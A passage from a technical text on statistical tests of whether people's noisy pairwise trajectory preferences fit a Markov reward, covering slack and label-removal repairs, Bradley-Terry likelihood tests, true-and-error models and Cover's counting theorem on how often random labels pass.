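The most common way to make the program tolerate errors is to let each comparison miss its target by some amount ξᵢ, called slack, and to keep the total slack as small as possible:

minimize ξ₁ + … + ξ_N
subject to w·xᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every comparison.

This is still a linear program, and it always has a solution because the zero reward satisfies every inequality with a slack of 1. A slack below 1 means the reward ranks the pair as the labeler did, a slack of 1 means a tie, and a slack above 1 means the opposite order. Many versions add a penalty on the size of w, and its weight relative to the slack penalty controls how much misfit the program allows. The tolerance of Kim, Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, works similarly but gives every comparison the same allowance.

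Adding up the slack makes sense if mistakes happen mostly on pairs with similar returns. The slack for a contradicted label grows with the difference in return. It is 2 when the returns differ by 1 and 11 when they differ by 10. One mistake on an obvious pair can therefore distort the fitted reward more than several mistakes on close pairs.

The program can also absorb a real exchange violation. Take the labeler who compared 12 with 11 thirty times and 21 with 22 ten times, always choosing 12 and 21. Only the difference d = w₄ − w₃ between the two actions in s₁ matters, and the total slack is

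30 · max(0, 1 − d) + 10 · max(0, 1 + d).

The minimum total slack is 20, at d = 1. The thirty labels for the first pair need no slack, and the ten labels for the second need 2 each. The resulting Markov reward favors action 2 and makes ten correct labels look like mistakes.

The program returns the same reward and total slack for someone who always prefers action 2 in s₁, judges the same pairs equally often and makes ten mistakes. But the apparent mistakes occur in different places. If ten mistakes fell at random among forty labels, the chance of their being exactly the ten labels for the second pair would be about one in 850 million. The total slack doesn't show this evidence, so it helps to list the slack for each pair.

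### Removing the fewest labels

A second repair looks for the smallest set of labels whose removal lets a Markov reward fit the rest. We can write this as a program with a variable zᵢ for each comparison, equal to 1 if we remove it and 0 if we keep it:

minimize z₁ + … + z_N
subject to w·xᵢ ≥ 1 − M zᵢ for every comparison,

where M is a number large enough to make the inequality harmless when zᵢ = 1. Under a constant error rate below one half, a reward that contradicts k of the N labels gives the data a probability of eᵏ(1 − e)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. This is highest when k is smallest, so removing the fewest labels finds the most likely Markov reward. It assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, however close the call.

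This is not a linear program, because each zᵢ must be 0 or 1. The problem is NP-hard even when every trajectory is a single action taken in the same state. In that case, a Markov reward fits the comparisons if and only if they contain no cycle. Finding the fewest comparisons to remove so that no cycle remains is the feedback arc set problem, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. Exact solvers may still solve the problem for a given data set, but no known method is fast on every data set.

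We can often find upper and lower limits on the answer with less computation. For any reward from the slack program, the number of comparisons with a slack of at least 1 is an upper limit, because removing them leaves a set that the reward fits. The number of contradictions we can find that share no comparisons is a lower limit, because we must remove at least one label from each. In the example with forty labels, we can find ten such contradictions by pairing each of the ten labels for 21 over 22 with a different label for 12 over 11. The upper limit is also ten, so the answer is exactly ten.

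Like slack, removing labels can hide a real violation. In this example, the program deletes every label preferring 21 over 22 and keeps the other thirty labels because the experimenter showed the first pair more often. The program always succeeds, so success is not evidence for a Markov reward. The share of labels it removes is not decisive either, because if real violations affect 5% of the comparisons, removing 5% of the labels looks like an ordinary error rate.

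### Majority votes

A third approach is to ask the same person about each pair several times and run the feasibility check on the majority answers. With e = 0.1, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time with three answers per pair and 0.9% of the time with five. Both rates are too high for a large data set, because one wrong majority can make the whole program infeasible. For a 95% chance that the majorities for 1,000 pairs are all right, we need 15 answers per pair, or 15,000 labels. With e = 0.2, we need 35 answers per pair.

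Unlike the other two repairs, voting does not hide a real exchange violation. In the running example, the majority answers are very likely to be 12 over 11 and 21 over 22, so the check correctly fails. Voting also avoids the circularity described above because it does not use a Markov reward to decide which labels are wrong.

Majority voting assumes a stable preference, independent errors and an error rate well below one half on every pair. If a labeler makes the same mistake every time by overlooking a detail, the majority answer is wrong too. Voting also helps little when two trajectories have nearly equal utility. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a utility difference of 0.1 gives an error rate of 47.5%, and the majority of 15 answers is still wrong about 42% of the time. A tester can leave out pairs with nearly even votes, but then the check doesn't test those preferences.

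### Learning from noisy comparisons

Close calls also limit what any method can learn from noisy labels. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies utilities that are weighted sums of m known features. Undiscounted returns have this form, with visit counts as the features. The learner sees randomly drawn, labeled pairs and must predict how the true utility ranks new pairs from the same distribution. Learning is efficient if the number of comparisons it needs grows at most polynomially with m, 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is the share of new pairs the learner may get wrong and δ is the allowed chance of exceeding that share.

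Without noise, a number of comparisons proportional to (m + log(1/δ))/ε is enough. With noise, efficient learning is impossible in general if the link function is continuous at zero (Theorem 2), as it is in the Bradley-Terry model and most other common models. Continuity means that the error rate approaches one half as the difference in utility approaches zero. The proof uses a source that always produces the same pair, with utilities so close that each label is almost a coin toss. With a Bradley-Terry difference of 0.01, a label is right 50.25% of the time. The majority is then right with 95% probability only after about 108,000 labels, and halving the difference quadruples that number.

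The theorem is about learning, but the same difficulty affects tests. Suppose one labeler strongly prefers 12 to 11 and very slightly prefers 22 to 21. A second labeler shares the strong preference but very slightly prefers 21 to 22. A Markov reward can rank both pairs correctly for the first labeler but not for the second, and distinguishing the two labelers requires a huge number of labels on the second pair. So with a fixed number of labels, no test of whether a Markov reward ranks every pair correctly can guarantee a low error rate for all labelers. A guarantee has to exclude violations that depend on very small differences in utility. The stricter hypothesis about choice probabilities is easier to test here, because under the Bradley-Terry model a strong preference on one pair and near-indifference on the other rule out a Markov reward.

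Theorem 2 concerns the worst possible source of pairs. Ge and colleagues also prove a positive result for sources that rarely produce close calls. Their Tsybakov noise condition requires that for every t up to one half, the share of pairs with an error rate of at least ½ − t is at most

A · t^(α/(1−α)),

where A and α are constants and α is between 0 and 1. With α = ½, for instance, at most 0.05A of the pairs may have an error rate of 45% or more. The features must also be well spread, without too much or too little probability in any region near the center and with few extreme values. Learning is then efficient, although the number of comparisons grows quickly as α approaches zero. Visit counts are whole numbers, so they don't satisfy the second condition exactly, and the theorem is only a rough guide for finite sets of states and actions. Continuous features, such as speed or distance,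 may satisfy it.

A more important limitation for testing is that all these results assume the true utility is a weighted sum of the features. When the features are visit counts, this assumption is the Markov hypothesis itself. If it is false, the algorithms still return a reward, but the theorems don't establish how well it will predict.

Ge and colleagues obtain stronger results when the learner chooses the pairs. The learner can then estimate the weights themselves efficiently, even from noisy labels, whereas with pairs from an arbitrary source this can be impossible even without noise. Testers who choose their pairs can also avoid near-ties by showing each pair a few times, setting aside those on which the labeler's answer keeps changing, and collecting new labels for the rest.

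## Statistical tests of a Markov reward from noisy labels

Even if a Markov reward expresses someone's preferences exactly, their noisy labels will contradict each other. A test therefore has to show that the contradictions go beyond what noise would produce, and for this we need to state the hypothesis in terms of choice probabilities. If a labeler judged the same pair again and again under the same conditions, the share of times they chose each trajectory would settle at some probability. A Markov reward limits which probabilities can occur together, and the limits depend on what we assume about the noise:

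- **Known link function.** The probability of choosing τ over τ′ is g(G(τ) − G(τ′)) for some Markov reward, with g fixed in advance, usually as the logistic curve.
- **Unknown link function.** The same formula holds for some non-decreasing g that is the same for every pair.
- **Order only.** The labeler chooses the trajectory with the higher return more than half the time, but how much more can differ from pair to pair.

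Each assumption leads to a different test. All the tests below have a 5% level, meaning they reject the Markov hypothesis at most about 5% of the time when it is true. The sample sizes give 80% power, which is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is false. The calculations assume that labels are independent, which is open to dispute.

### Comparing three Bradley-Terry fits

Suppose the labeler of the running example judges all six pairs of the trajectories 11, 12, 21 and 22 many times each. We can fit three models to the labels, each a special case of the one before:

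- The **free model** gives every pair its own choice probability, so it has six parameters.
- The **score model** gives every trajectory a score u and applies the logistic curve to the difference in scores. It has three parameters, because adding a constant to all four scores changes nothing.
- The **additive model** requires the scores to be returns under a Markov reward. It has two parameters, the difference in reward between the two actions in s₀ and the same difference in s₁.

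For each model, we find the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the difference between two models' maximum log-likelihoods. If the smaller model is true and every pair has many labels, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the difference in the number of parameters. The score model has three fewer parameters than the free model, so we reject a trajectory utility with a logistic link if the statistic exceeds 7.81. The additive model has one fewer parameter than the score model, so we reject additivity if the statistic exceeds 3.84.

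For example, suppose each pair has 40 labels. In each of the four pairs that compare a trajectory with two different actions to one with a repeated action, the labeler chooses the one with different actions 28 times. The other two pairs split 20 to 20. Scores of 0.85 for 12 and 21 and 0 for 11 and 22 reproduce these shares exactly, so the first statistic is zero and the labels fit a trajectory utility. The best additive fit gives both actions the same reward in each state and predicts 50% for every pair. The second statistic is 26.3, far above 3.84, so the labels do not fit a Markov reward.

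If the score model fails, the labeler may still have a utility with a different link function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must choose A over C 88% of the time. A labeler who instead chooses A over C 75% of the time violates the score model but still ranks the three consistently. The additivity test assumes the score model, so its result is hard to interpret if that model fails.

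In larger data sets, the free model has one parameter per distinct pair. The score model has T − 1 parameters if the comparisons link all T trajectories together. The additive model has as many parameters as there are linearly independent difference vectors. If every trajectory appears in only one pair, as in many preference data sets, the score model can fit whatever the free model fits, so comparing the two models provides no test.

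### How many labels the additivity test needs

Additivity fails in the running example when the preference between the second actions depends on the first. We can measure this dependence by the interaction

δ = [u(12) − u(11)] − [u(22) − u(21)],

which is zero under any Markov reward. Its unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. An interaction of 1 could mean that the labeler chooses 12 over 11 62% of the time but 22 over 21 only 38% of the time. If all the choices are close to even, we can work out the number of labels n needed per pair:

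1. A label with choice probability p carries information p(1 − p) about the log-odds, which is about ¼ when p is near ½.
2. With n labels on each of the six pairs, a weighted sum of the scores whose weights add up to zero has a variance equal to the sum of the squared weights divided by n. The weights in δ are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so its variance is 4/n and its standard error is 2/√n.
3. For 80% power at the 5% level, δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. This gives √n = 5.6/δ, or n ≈ 31/δ².

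Detecting an interaction of 1 logit therefore takes about 31 labels per pair, or about 190 in all. Detecting an interaction of half a logit takes four times as many.

Two of the six pairs, 11 with 22 and 12 with 21, provide no information about δ because it enters both scores in each pair with the same sign. Leaving these pairs out reduces the total to about 126 labels. They are useful only for checking the score model.

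### Pairs that must have equal probabilities

We can also test additivity without knowing the link function. Two pairs with the same difference vector have the same difference in return under every Markov reward. If both pairs share a link function, they must have the same choice probability. In the running example, 12 against 11 and 22 against 21 are two such pairs, so under these assumptions the labeler chooses 12 over 11 as often as 22 over 21, apart from chance variation.

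This is an ordinary comparison of two proportions. To distinguish probabilities p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, each pair needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

labels. Distinguishing 0.7 from 0.5 takes about 93 labels per pair. If the labeler chooses 12 over 11 70% of the time and 22 over 21 only 30% of the time, 24 per pair are enough.

By the same reasoning, if one difference vector is the negative of another, the two choice probabilities must add up to 1. If a difference vector is zero, as it is for ab against ba with a stationary, undiscounted reward, the choice probability must be 50%. Testing this requires only one pair, and about 47 labels can distinguish 70% from 50%. If more than two pairs share a difference vector, a chi-squared test can compare all their proportions at once.

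If the only comparisons are 12 with 11 and 22 with 21, the likelihood ratio test of additivity also tests whether the two probabilities are equal, so assuming a logistic curve gains nothing. The assumption helps when no two pairs share a difference vector. In Slinko's earlier example (ac over bb, bc over ad, bd over cc), the difference vectors are all different but sum to zero, so under the additive Bradley-Terry model the log-odds must also sum to zero. If a labeler makes each of these choices 60% of the time, the log-odds sum to 1.2, which violates the model. Under a different link function, the log-odds could have a nonzero sum.

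The equality test requires the noise to be the same for both pairs. The labeler described earlier, who chooses 12 over 11 in 90% of showings and 22 over 21 in 60%, will fail the test with about 32 labels per pair, even though a Markov reward ranks both pairs correctly.

### Using only the majority preferences

If the noise can differ between pairs, we can rely only on which trajectory the labeler chooses more than half the time. In the running example, a violation means that the probability of choosing 12 over 11 and the probability of choosing 21 over 22 are both above ½. Under any Markov reward, at least one of them is ½ or less. We can therefore test each probability against ½ with a one-sided test at the 5% level, and reject the Markov hypothesis if both tests reject. Neither test needs a stricter level, because we can falsely reject the hypothesis only if the test of a probability that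 is really ½ or less wrongly rejects.

If both probabilities are 70%, this takes about 49 labels per pair, roughly twice as many as the equality test needs for the same labeler. If both are 55%, it takes more than 800. If the labeler always gives the same answer for a pair, five labels per pair are enough, since five identical answers would have a probability of only 3% if the true probability were ½. Longer violations require more labels per pair because every majority has to be significant. The contradiction among four sets of tokens described earlier would take about 61 labels per pair at 70%.

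As with the rechecked answers earlier, the labels used to find an apparent contradiction can't also be used to test it. One solution is to find the contradiction with half of the labels and test it with the other half.

Order-constrained inference tests all possible violations at once. In the running example, the six choice probabilities are a point in a six-dimensional cube. Dividing each axis at ½ gives 64 smaller cubes, one for each pattern of majority preferences. Only 24 of these patterns, the rankings counted earlier, contain no cycle, and a Markov reward can produce 8 of them. The hypothesis is that the true point lies in one of those 8 cubes. If the observed shares lie in one of them, the fit is perfect and no further test is needed. Otherwise, we find the point in the 8 cubes that makes the labels most probable and compare its likelihood with that of the observed shares.

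This point lies on the boundary of the allowed region, where at least one probability is exactly ½, so the usual chi-squared distribution does not apply. Suppose the hypothesis is that a single probability is at least ½, and its true value is exactly ½. About half of all data sets then satisfy the hypothesis and have a statistic of zero. For the rest, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The correct 5% threshold is therefore 2.71 instead of 3.84. With more pairs, the distribution is a weighted mixture of several chi-squared distributions, and the weights depend on the shape of the region near the best-fitting point.

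This theory comes largely from research on transitivity. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, use it to test whether a person's majority choices are free of cycles. They also recount that Amos Tversky reported cyclic preferences between gambles in several people in 1969, but a later reanalysis using the right distribution found that only one of these violations was significant.

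### Errors or changing preferences

Testing majority preferences makes sense if a labeler has one stable preference for each pair and sometimes errs. Regenwetter and colleagues prefer an account in which people make no errors but their preferences vary, so they answer each question according to the ranking they hold at that moment. They object, among other things, that the error account treats someone who chooses A over B about half the time as extremely unreliable, when that person may simply prefer A at some times and B at others.

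The same data can fit one account and violate the other. Someone who holds the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Their majority choices form a cycle even though they never hold a cyclic preference, which is Condorcet's voting paradox within a single person. To allow for this, Regenwetter and colleagues instead test the triangle inequality, which requires the three probabilities to add up to at most 2 because every ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle.

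For up to five items, a mixture of rankings can produce a set of choice probabilities if and only if every triangle inequality holds. Larger sets require further conditions, at least 488 million for eight items. With five gambles, only 5% of all possible combinations of probabilities satisfy the triangle inequalities. The researchers tested majority transitivity and the mixture hypothesis on 54 data sets, from 18 people who each judged three sets of five gambles. Thirty-four data sets fitted both hypotheses perfectly. Three significantly violated majority transitivity and two significantly violated the mixture hypothesis, about as many as chance alone would produce.

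We can extend the triangle inequality to Markov rewards. If the difference vectors of k comparisons add up to zero, any Markov reward agrees with at most k − 1 of them. So if a labeler's answers come from a changing Markov reward, without errors, the k choice probabilities add up to at most k − 1. In Slinko's example, k is 3, so the bound is 2. If a labeler makes each choice 60% of the time, the probabilities add up to 1.8, which a changing Markov reward can produce. But the majority preferences are still an exchange violation, so the order-only test will reject a Markov reward once there are enough labels.

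With two comparisons, the limit is 1, so the two probabilities can't both be above ½. The violation in the running example therefore counts against a Markov reward under either account, even if the labeler's reward changes and their error rates differ between the two pairs. This is a good reason to look for violations that involve only two comparisons. The equality test also allows for changing rewards, because every Markov reward ranks 12 and 11 the same way as 22 and 21. However, the labeler must see both pairs under the same conditions. If they judge one pair in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a change in their reward in between could look like an effect of history. Mixing the pairs in random order prevents this.

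### Why average choice probabilities can mislead

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), Michael Birnbaum argues that both of these tests of transitivity use the wrong data. He constructs two hypothetical people who each answer three questions in each of 100 rounds. One always gives transitive answers but switches between three rankings. The other gives cyclic answers in every round, following one cycle in 66 rounds and the reverse cycle in 34. The two people make each choice at nearly the same rate, about two-thirds of the time, and both satisfy the triangle inequality, so only the combination of answers within each round distinguishes them.

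All three tests of a Markov reward can pass even when a labeler's preferences fit no Markov reward in any round. Suppose a labeler wants the two actions to differ in half of the rounds and to match in the other half. They choose 12 over 11 half the time and 22 over 21 half the time. Every test passes because the two probabilities are equal, the interaction is zero and there are no majority preferences.

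Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model. It assumes that a person has fixed true preferences within a round, which may change between rounds, and that errors are independent. Each pair appears twice per round, separated by other questions. If p is the probability that the person truly prefers A to B and e is the error rate for that pair, then

P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
P(B both times) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²
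P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e).

The last line is the formula used earlier to estimate error rates from repeated labels. A person with p = ½ and e = 0.1 repeats their answer within a round 82% of the time. Someone who draws a new preference for every question, and also chooses A half the time, repeats their answer only 50% of the time.

For the running example, we would show each of the two pairs twice per round, which gives 16 possible combinations of answers. Two of the model's five free parameters are error rates, and the other three set the probabilities of the four combinations of true preferences. A Markov reward rules out two of those combinations, 12 with 21 and 11 with 22, so the test compares the full model with one that sets both probabilities to zero. The labeler who alternates between wanting different and matching actions, with a 10% error rate, would choose 12 and 21 both times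 in about 33 of 100 rounds, and 11 and 22 both times in another 33. This labeler would choose each of the two combinations that a Markov reward allows both times in fewer than one round in 100. The usual chi-squared threshold with two degrees of freedom rejects too rarely, because zero is the lowest value a probability can take, but simulated data can provide a better threshold.

### Evidence on the two accounts

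Birnbaum compared the accounts on data from 327 people who each made ten choices between gambles twice. A misfit statistic above 6.63 is significant at the 1% level. The model that treats a person's two answers to a question as independent had statistics of at least 76.75 on all ten choices, while the true-and-error model, with the same number of parameters, had statistics of at most 3.72. However, the data were pooled across people, and differences in their stable preferences would produce some dependence even if each person's answers were independent.

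The evidence within individuals is more relevant. Birnbaum reanalyzed the answers of Regenwetter and colleagues' 18 participants, who had judged every pair in each of 20 rounds. The experimenters had inserted unrelated questions to make people forget earlier answers, but for 15 of the 18, answers from rounds further apart still agreed less. This is strong evidence against preferences drawn independently for each question. It doesn't establish the error account, since preferences that drift slowly without errors would produce the same pattern. But Birnbaum also reports that some people choose a gamble that is plainly worse in every respect, which changes of preference alone can't easily explain.

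The main argument for using averages is that they require less data. Five items form ten pairs, which give ten average probabilities but 1,024 possible combinations of answers in each round. An experiment of realistic size would not produce most of these combinations even once. Testing a few pairs chosen in advance, such as the two in the running example, avoids this problem.

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, applied the model to 100 people who judged 11 sets of three gambles, each pair twice. He found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three sets, held by an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of participants. Fixing the probability of cycles at zero made the fit significantly worse in all three. In the first, 26 people gave the same cyclic answers both times. The model as a whole fitted this set badly, so the repeated answers are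 better evidence than the estimate of 51%. Participants had ranked the gambles between the two rounds, which could have changed their preferences. The results show that some inconsistencies repeat too often to be slips, but not how common cycles are among trajectory comparisons, because the original experimenters designed the gambles to provoke cycles.

Another way to make answers independent is to ask each person only once. In McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, participants chose from sets of items in 32 domains, such as pizza toppings and travel itineraries. Each person saw one set per domain, and 40 people saw each set. This makes independence plausible, but the choice probabilities now describe a population. The researchers point out that because the triangle inequality is linear, it holds for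 the population if it holds for every individual. Majority transitivity can fail for the population even when it holds for every individual.

For the same reason, the equality test and the k − 1 limit remain valid for a random sample of labelers who each have their own Markov reward, as long as each labeler satisfies the prediction. The Bradley-Terry tests are not valid for such a sample, because an average of logistic curves is not logistic.

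### Testing the score model with many trajectories

The chi-squared approximation for the score model becomes unreliable when there are many trajectories and few labels per pair. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) develops a test for this situation. In this model, also called the Bradley-Terry model, each of n items has a positive strength αᵢ, the exponential of its score, and j beats i with probability αⱼ/(αᵢ + αⱼ).

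Their test measures how far the true choice probabilities are from the nearest Bradley-Terry model. They call this the separation distance. In outline, it is the square root of the summed squared differences in probability, which they divide by n to get roughly the typical difference per pair. The nearest model is hard to find directly, so they use a random walk over the items. From item i, the walk picks an opponent j at random and moves there with the probability that j beats i. (The walk is a Markov chain, but this has no connection with Markov rewards.) Let πᵢ be the long-run share of time at item i. The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when

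(πᵢ + πⱼ)pᵢⱼ = πⱼ

for every observed pair, where pᵢⱼ is the probability that j beats i. The test adds up the squared violations of this equation, with a correction for sampling noise that requires at least two labels per pair. Makur and Singh prove that the square root of this sum, suitably scaled, matches the separation distance up to constant factors.

They also determine how small a misfit any test can detect. The critical threshold is the smallest separation at which some test can keep the sum of its worst-case probabilities of false rejection and missed misfit at ½ or below. When every pair among n items has k labels in each order of presentation, this threshold is proportional to 1/√(nk). Their test achieves this rate, and no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The total number of labels N is about n²k, so the threshold is also proportional to √(n/N). With a fixed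 number of labels, quadrupling the number of trajectories doubles the smallest detectable misfit. The theory excludes choice probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

The proofs do not give a usable cutoff for rejection, so Makur and Singh suggest two ways to find one. The simpler is to simulate data from many random Bradley-Terry models and take the 95th percentile of the statistic. The other is a permutation test, which rearranges the real data in ways that do not change its probability under the Bradley-Terry model. It first shuffles the results of "i against j" with those of "j against i". It then reverses cycles in the results, such as j beating i, k beating j and i beating k. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic would be if the model were true.

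In one-day cricket matches between eight national teams from 1999 to 2017, the statistic was above the cutoff for most of the periods tested. Makur and Singh attribute this partly to home advantage, since their test treats home and away matches as different comparisons. In American football, the model fitted 15 teams well over a few seasons but failed over longer periods, probably because the teams' strengths had changed. Trajectory labels can have similar problems. A habit of choosing the clip on the left would act like home advantage, and a labeler whose standards drift over weeks would resemble a changing team. Either could cause a rejection even if history within a trajectory had no effect.

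### Other link functions, and what the score tests leave out

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend the approach to any given link function that meets some smoothness conditions, including the normal curve of Thurstone's classic model. They fit the scores to half of the labels and use the other half to measure how far the choice probabilities are from the fitted ones. The threshold is again proportional to 1/√(nk) when every pair has labels. The same upper limit holds for sparser sets of comparisons, even if these fall into unconnected groups whose scores we can't put on a common scale. Their limits on the error probabilities remain valid if an experimenter checks the results after every round and stops early, whereas an ordinary 5% test used this way would reject too often.

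The test was applied to people's comparisons of chatbot responses, with the labels divided into halves at random many times. The statistic exceeded the cutoff for rejecting the Bradley-Terry model in about 10% of the divisions with a small number of chatbots, and in about 60% with 21. The model, which gives each chatbot one score, therefore seems to fit a small group better than a large one.

These tests check whether each item has one score under a given link function, which is the hypothesis the score model represents. They don't check whether scores add up along a trajectory. If the labeler of the running example gives 12 and 21 a score of 1, gives 11 and 22 a score of 0, and follows the Bradley-Terry model, the labels will count as a perfect fit under both of Makur and Singh's tests, however many there are. The 2025 definition lets us restrict the scores to a convex set, and the returns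 under all Markov rewards form such a set. The same procedure could therefore test additivity if we fitted rewards instead of free scores, but Makur and Singh's experiments don't include this.

The permutation idea also extends to additivity. Under the additive Bradley-Terry model, given the trajectory pairs the labeler judged, the probability of the labels depends only on the winners' total visits to each state-action pair. Reversing a group of labels whose difference vectors sum to zero leaves these totals unchanged, and so does not change the probability of the data. Such a group is a certificate of infeasibility. In the running example, we can reverse one label for 12 over 11 together with one for 21 over 22, or one for 11 over 12 together with one for 22 over 21.

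With only these two pairs, comparing the real labels with all such rearrangements is Fisher's exact test, a standard method that is valid for small samples. It works even when unanimous answers make the score model's estimates infinite. If a labeler compares each pair four times and always chooses 12 over 11 and 21 over 22, only 2 of the 70 equally likely arrangements are as extreme. The p-value is about 3%, so eight labels are enough to reject an additive Bradley-Terry model at the 5% level.

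## Why small or poorly chosen comparison sets rarely reject

A set of comparisons can pass the feasibility check because the labeler's preferences fit a Markov reward, or because almost any answers to the same questions would have passed. To find out which is more likely, we can calculate how often labels decided by coin toss would pass. If they nearly always do, a pass provides little evidence about the labeler.

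### Counting the label sets that pass

Each of N unlabeled pairs of trajectories gives a vector zᵢ, the difference between the two trajectories' visit counts. The rewards w with w·zᵢ = 0 give both trajectories the same return. They form a plane through the origin, and a label requires w to lie on one side of it. The N planes divide the space of rewards into regions. Rewards in the same region produce the same N labels, and rewards in different regions disagree on at least one, so the number of label sets that pass equals the number of regions.

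We can count the regions by adding one plane at a time. A new plane splits every region it passes through and leaves the others whole. The number it splits is the number of pieces into which the earlier planes cut the new plane, which has one dimension fewer. If C(N, d) is the number of regions for N planes in d dimensions, then

C(N, d) = C(N − 1, d) + C(N − 1, d − 1).

A single plane makes two regions, and in one dimension there are never more than two. It follows that C(N, d) is twice the number of ways to choose at most d − 1 items from N − 1. Dividing by the 2ᴺ possible label sets gives

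P(pass) = P(at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses).

Kuchelmeister (2024), in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*, traces the count to Ludwig Schläfli and the probability to several authors of the 1960s, including Thomas Cover, after whom people usually name the theorem. For 12 dimensions it gives these chances:

| Comparisons | Coin-toss labels pass |
|---|---|
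| 12 | 100% |
| 18 | 93% |
| 24 | 50% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 36 | 2% |
| 48 | 0.02% |

If the number of comparisons N is no greater than the number of dimensions d, every possible set of answers passes. The chance that random answers pass is always one half at N = 2d, and it falls more steeply around that point when d is larger.

### The right number of dimensions

In the formula, d is the number of dimensions the difference vectors span, which is the rank of the matrix whose rows are those vectors. It is usually smaller than the number of state-action pairs. If all trajectories are equally long, the entries of each difference vector sum to zero, which removes one dimension. With ten states and four actions, that leaves 39 for a stationary reward. A stage-dependent reward loses one dimension at every time step, so twenty steps leave 20 × 39 = 780. This is also the number of independent equations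 that Drago and colleagues need to recover such a reward from exact choice probabilities. Coin-toss labels therefore pass half the time with 78 comparisons if the reward must be stationary, and with 1,560 if it can be stage-dependent.

The environment can remove more dimensions. In the course with gates described earlier, the agent passes every gate once, so each token it picks up means one fewer skip. Twelve gates therefore have 24 state-action pairs but only 12 dimensions. Using 24 in the formula would give coin-toss labels on 36 comparisons a 98% chance of passing, when the correct figure is at most 2%. Dimensions are also lost in any deterministic environment where all trajectories share a start state and a separate final state. The agent leaves each state, apart from the start, as often as it enters it. This gives one equation per state, so ten states and four actions leave at most 30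 dimensions.

The formula also assumes general position, meaning that any d of the vectors are linearly independent. Visit counts are small whole numbers, so two pairs often have the same or opposite difference vectors. Their planes then coincide and make fewer regions. The six pairs in the running example span two dimensions, so the formula gives 12 passing label sets out of 64 (19%). But the pairs produce only four different planes, so only 8 label sets pass (12.5%). The formula is therefore an upper limit on the pass rate for coin-toss labels on a fixed list of pairs.

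### Labels that carry a signal

Labels from a noisy labeler with a Markov reward are easier to fit than coin-flip labels. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) calculates how much easier for labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, by working out when logistic regression has a finite best fit. The labels pass the feasibility check if some reward ranks every pair as labeled. In that case, doubling the reward makes the labels more probable, so no finite reward is best.

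They assume normally distributed difference vectors and let N and d grow together. Labels then almost always pass if d/N is above a threshold, and almost never if it is below. Without a constant term in the model, the threshold is

min over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²],

where Z is a standard normal variable and V is the true difference in return, scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and counted as negative when the label is wrong. For coin-toss labels V is symmetric around zero, the expectation is (t² + 1)/2, and its minimum is one half, as in Cover's theorem. Simulations with 4,000 observations, which Candès and Sur checked with a linear program, matched the predicted thresholds closely.

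Later authors extended the result to other kinds of noise. Solving the formula for several labelers gives the number of comparisons per dimension at which passing becomes unlikely:

| Labels | Comparisons per dimension |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 2.0 |
| 22% wrong, equally likely on every pair | 2.3 |
| 22% wrong, mostly on close calls (Bradley-Terry) | 2.9 |
| 10% wrong, equally likely on every pair | 3.0 |
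| 5% wrong, equally likely on every pair | 3.8 |
| 5% wrong, mostly on close calls (Bradley-Terry) | 11 |

Mistakes on close calls are easier to fit because a small change in the reward can reverse those pairs. With 12 dimensions and a constant error rate of 10%, a labeler with perfectly Markov preferences starts to fail the plain check at around 36 comparisons. Random labels almost never pass at that size, so the check can distinguish the two only within a narrow range of sizes.

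The thresholds apply when d is large. For two dimensions and a constant error rate, Kuchelmeister gives an exact formula. With ten comparisons, the formula gives a 44% chance of passing for a labeler with a 10% error rate and 2% for coin tosses. A pass is therefore good evidence that the labeler isn't guessing, although most labelers with a 10% error rate would fail.

Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2026), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, prove a version for finite samples. Let B be the signal strength, roughly the typical difference in return in Bradley-Terry units. Once N exceeds a constant times B(d + t), the chance of a pass is at most e⁻ᵗ, and this threshold can't be lowered except by a constant factor. They also show that this result depends on having enough pairs with nearly equal returns. For some other distributions of difference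 vectors, the required number of comparisons grows exponentially with B because wrong labels become rare. For example, if the returns in every pair differ by 5, only about one label in 150 is wrong. Visit counts can cause this problem because they are whole numbers, so there may be no pairs with nearly equal returns.

Another bound, which Kuchelmeister attributes to Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, holds for any distribution and is more useful for interpreting a pass. Suppose we draw comparisons independently from one source, and every reward that isn't indifferent between all the pairs ranks at least a share q of them the wrong way, not counting ties. With at least 3d/q comparisons, the chance of passing is below 1 in 2ᵈ. For d = 12 and q = 5%, this means 720 comparisons and a chance below 1 in 4,096. If 720 comparisons pass, we can be confident that some Markov reward contradicts fewer than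 5% of the labels from that source. Wrong labels count the same as real violations in this bound, so a labeler with ordinary error rates will almost never pass a set of this size.

### Coverage matters more than the number of comparisons

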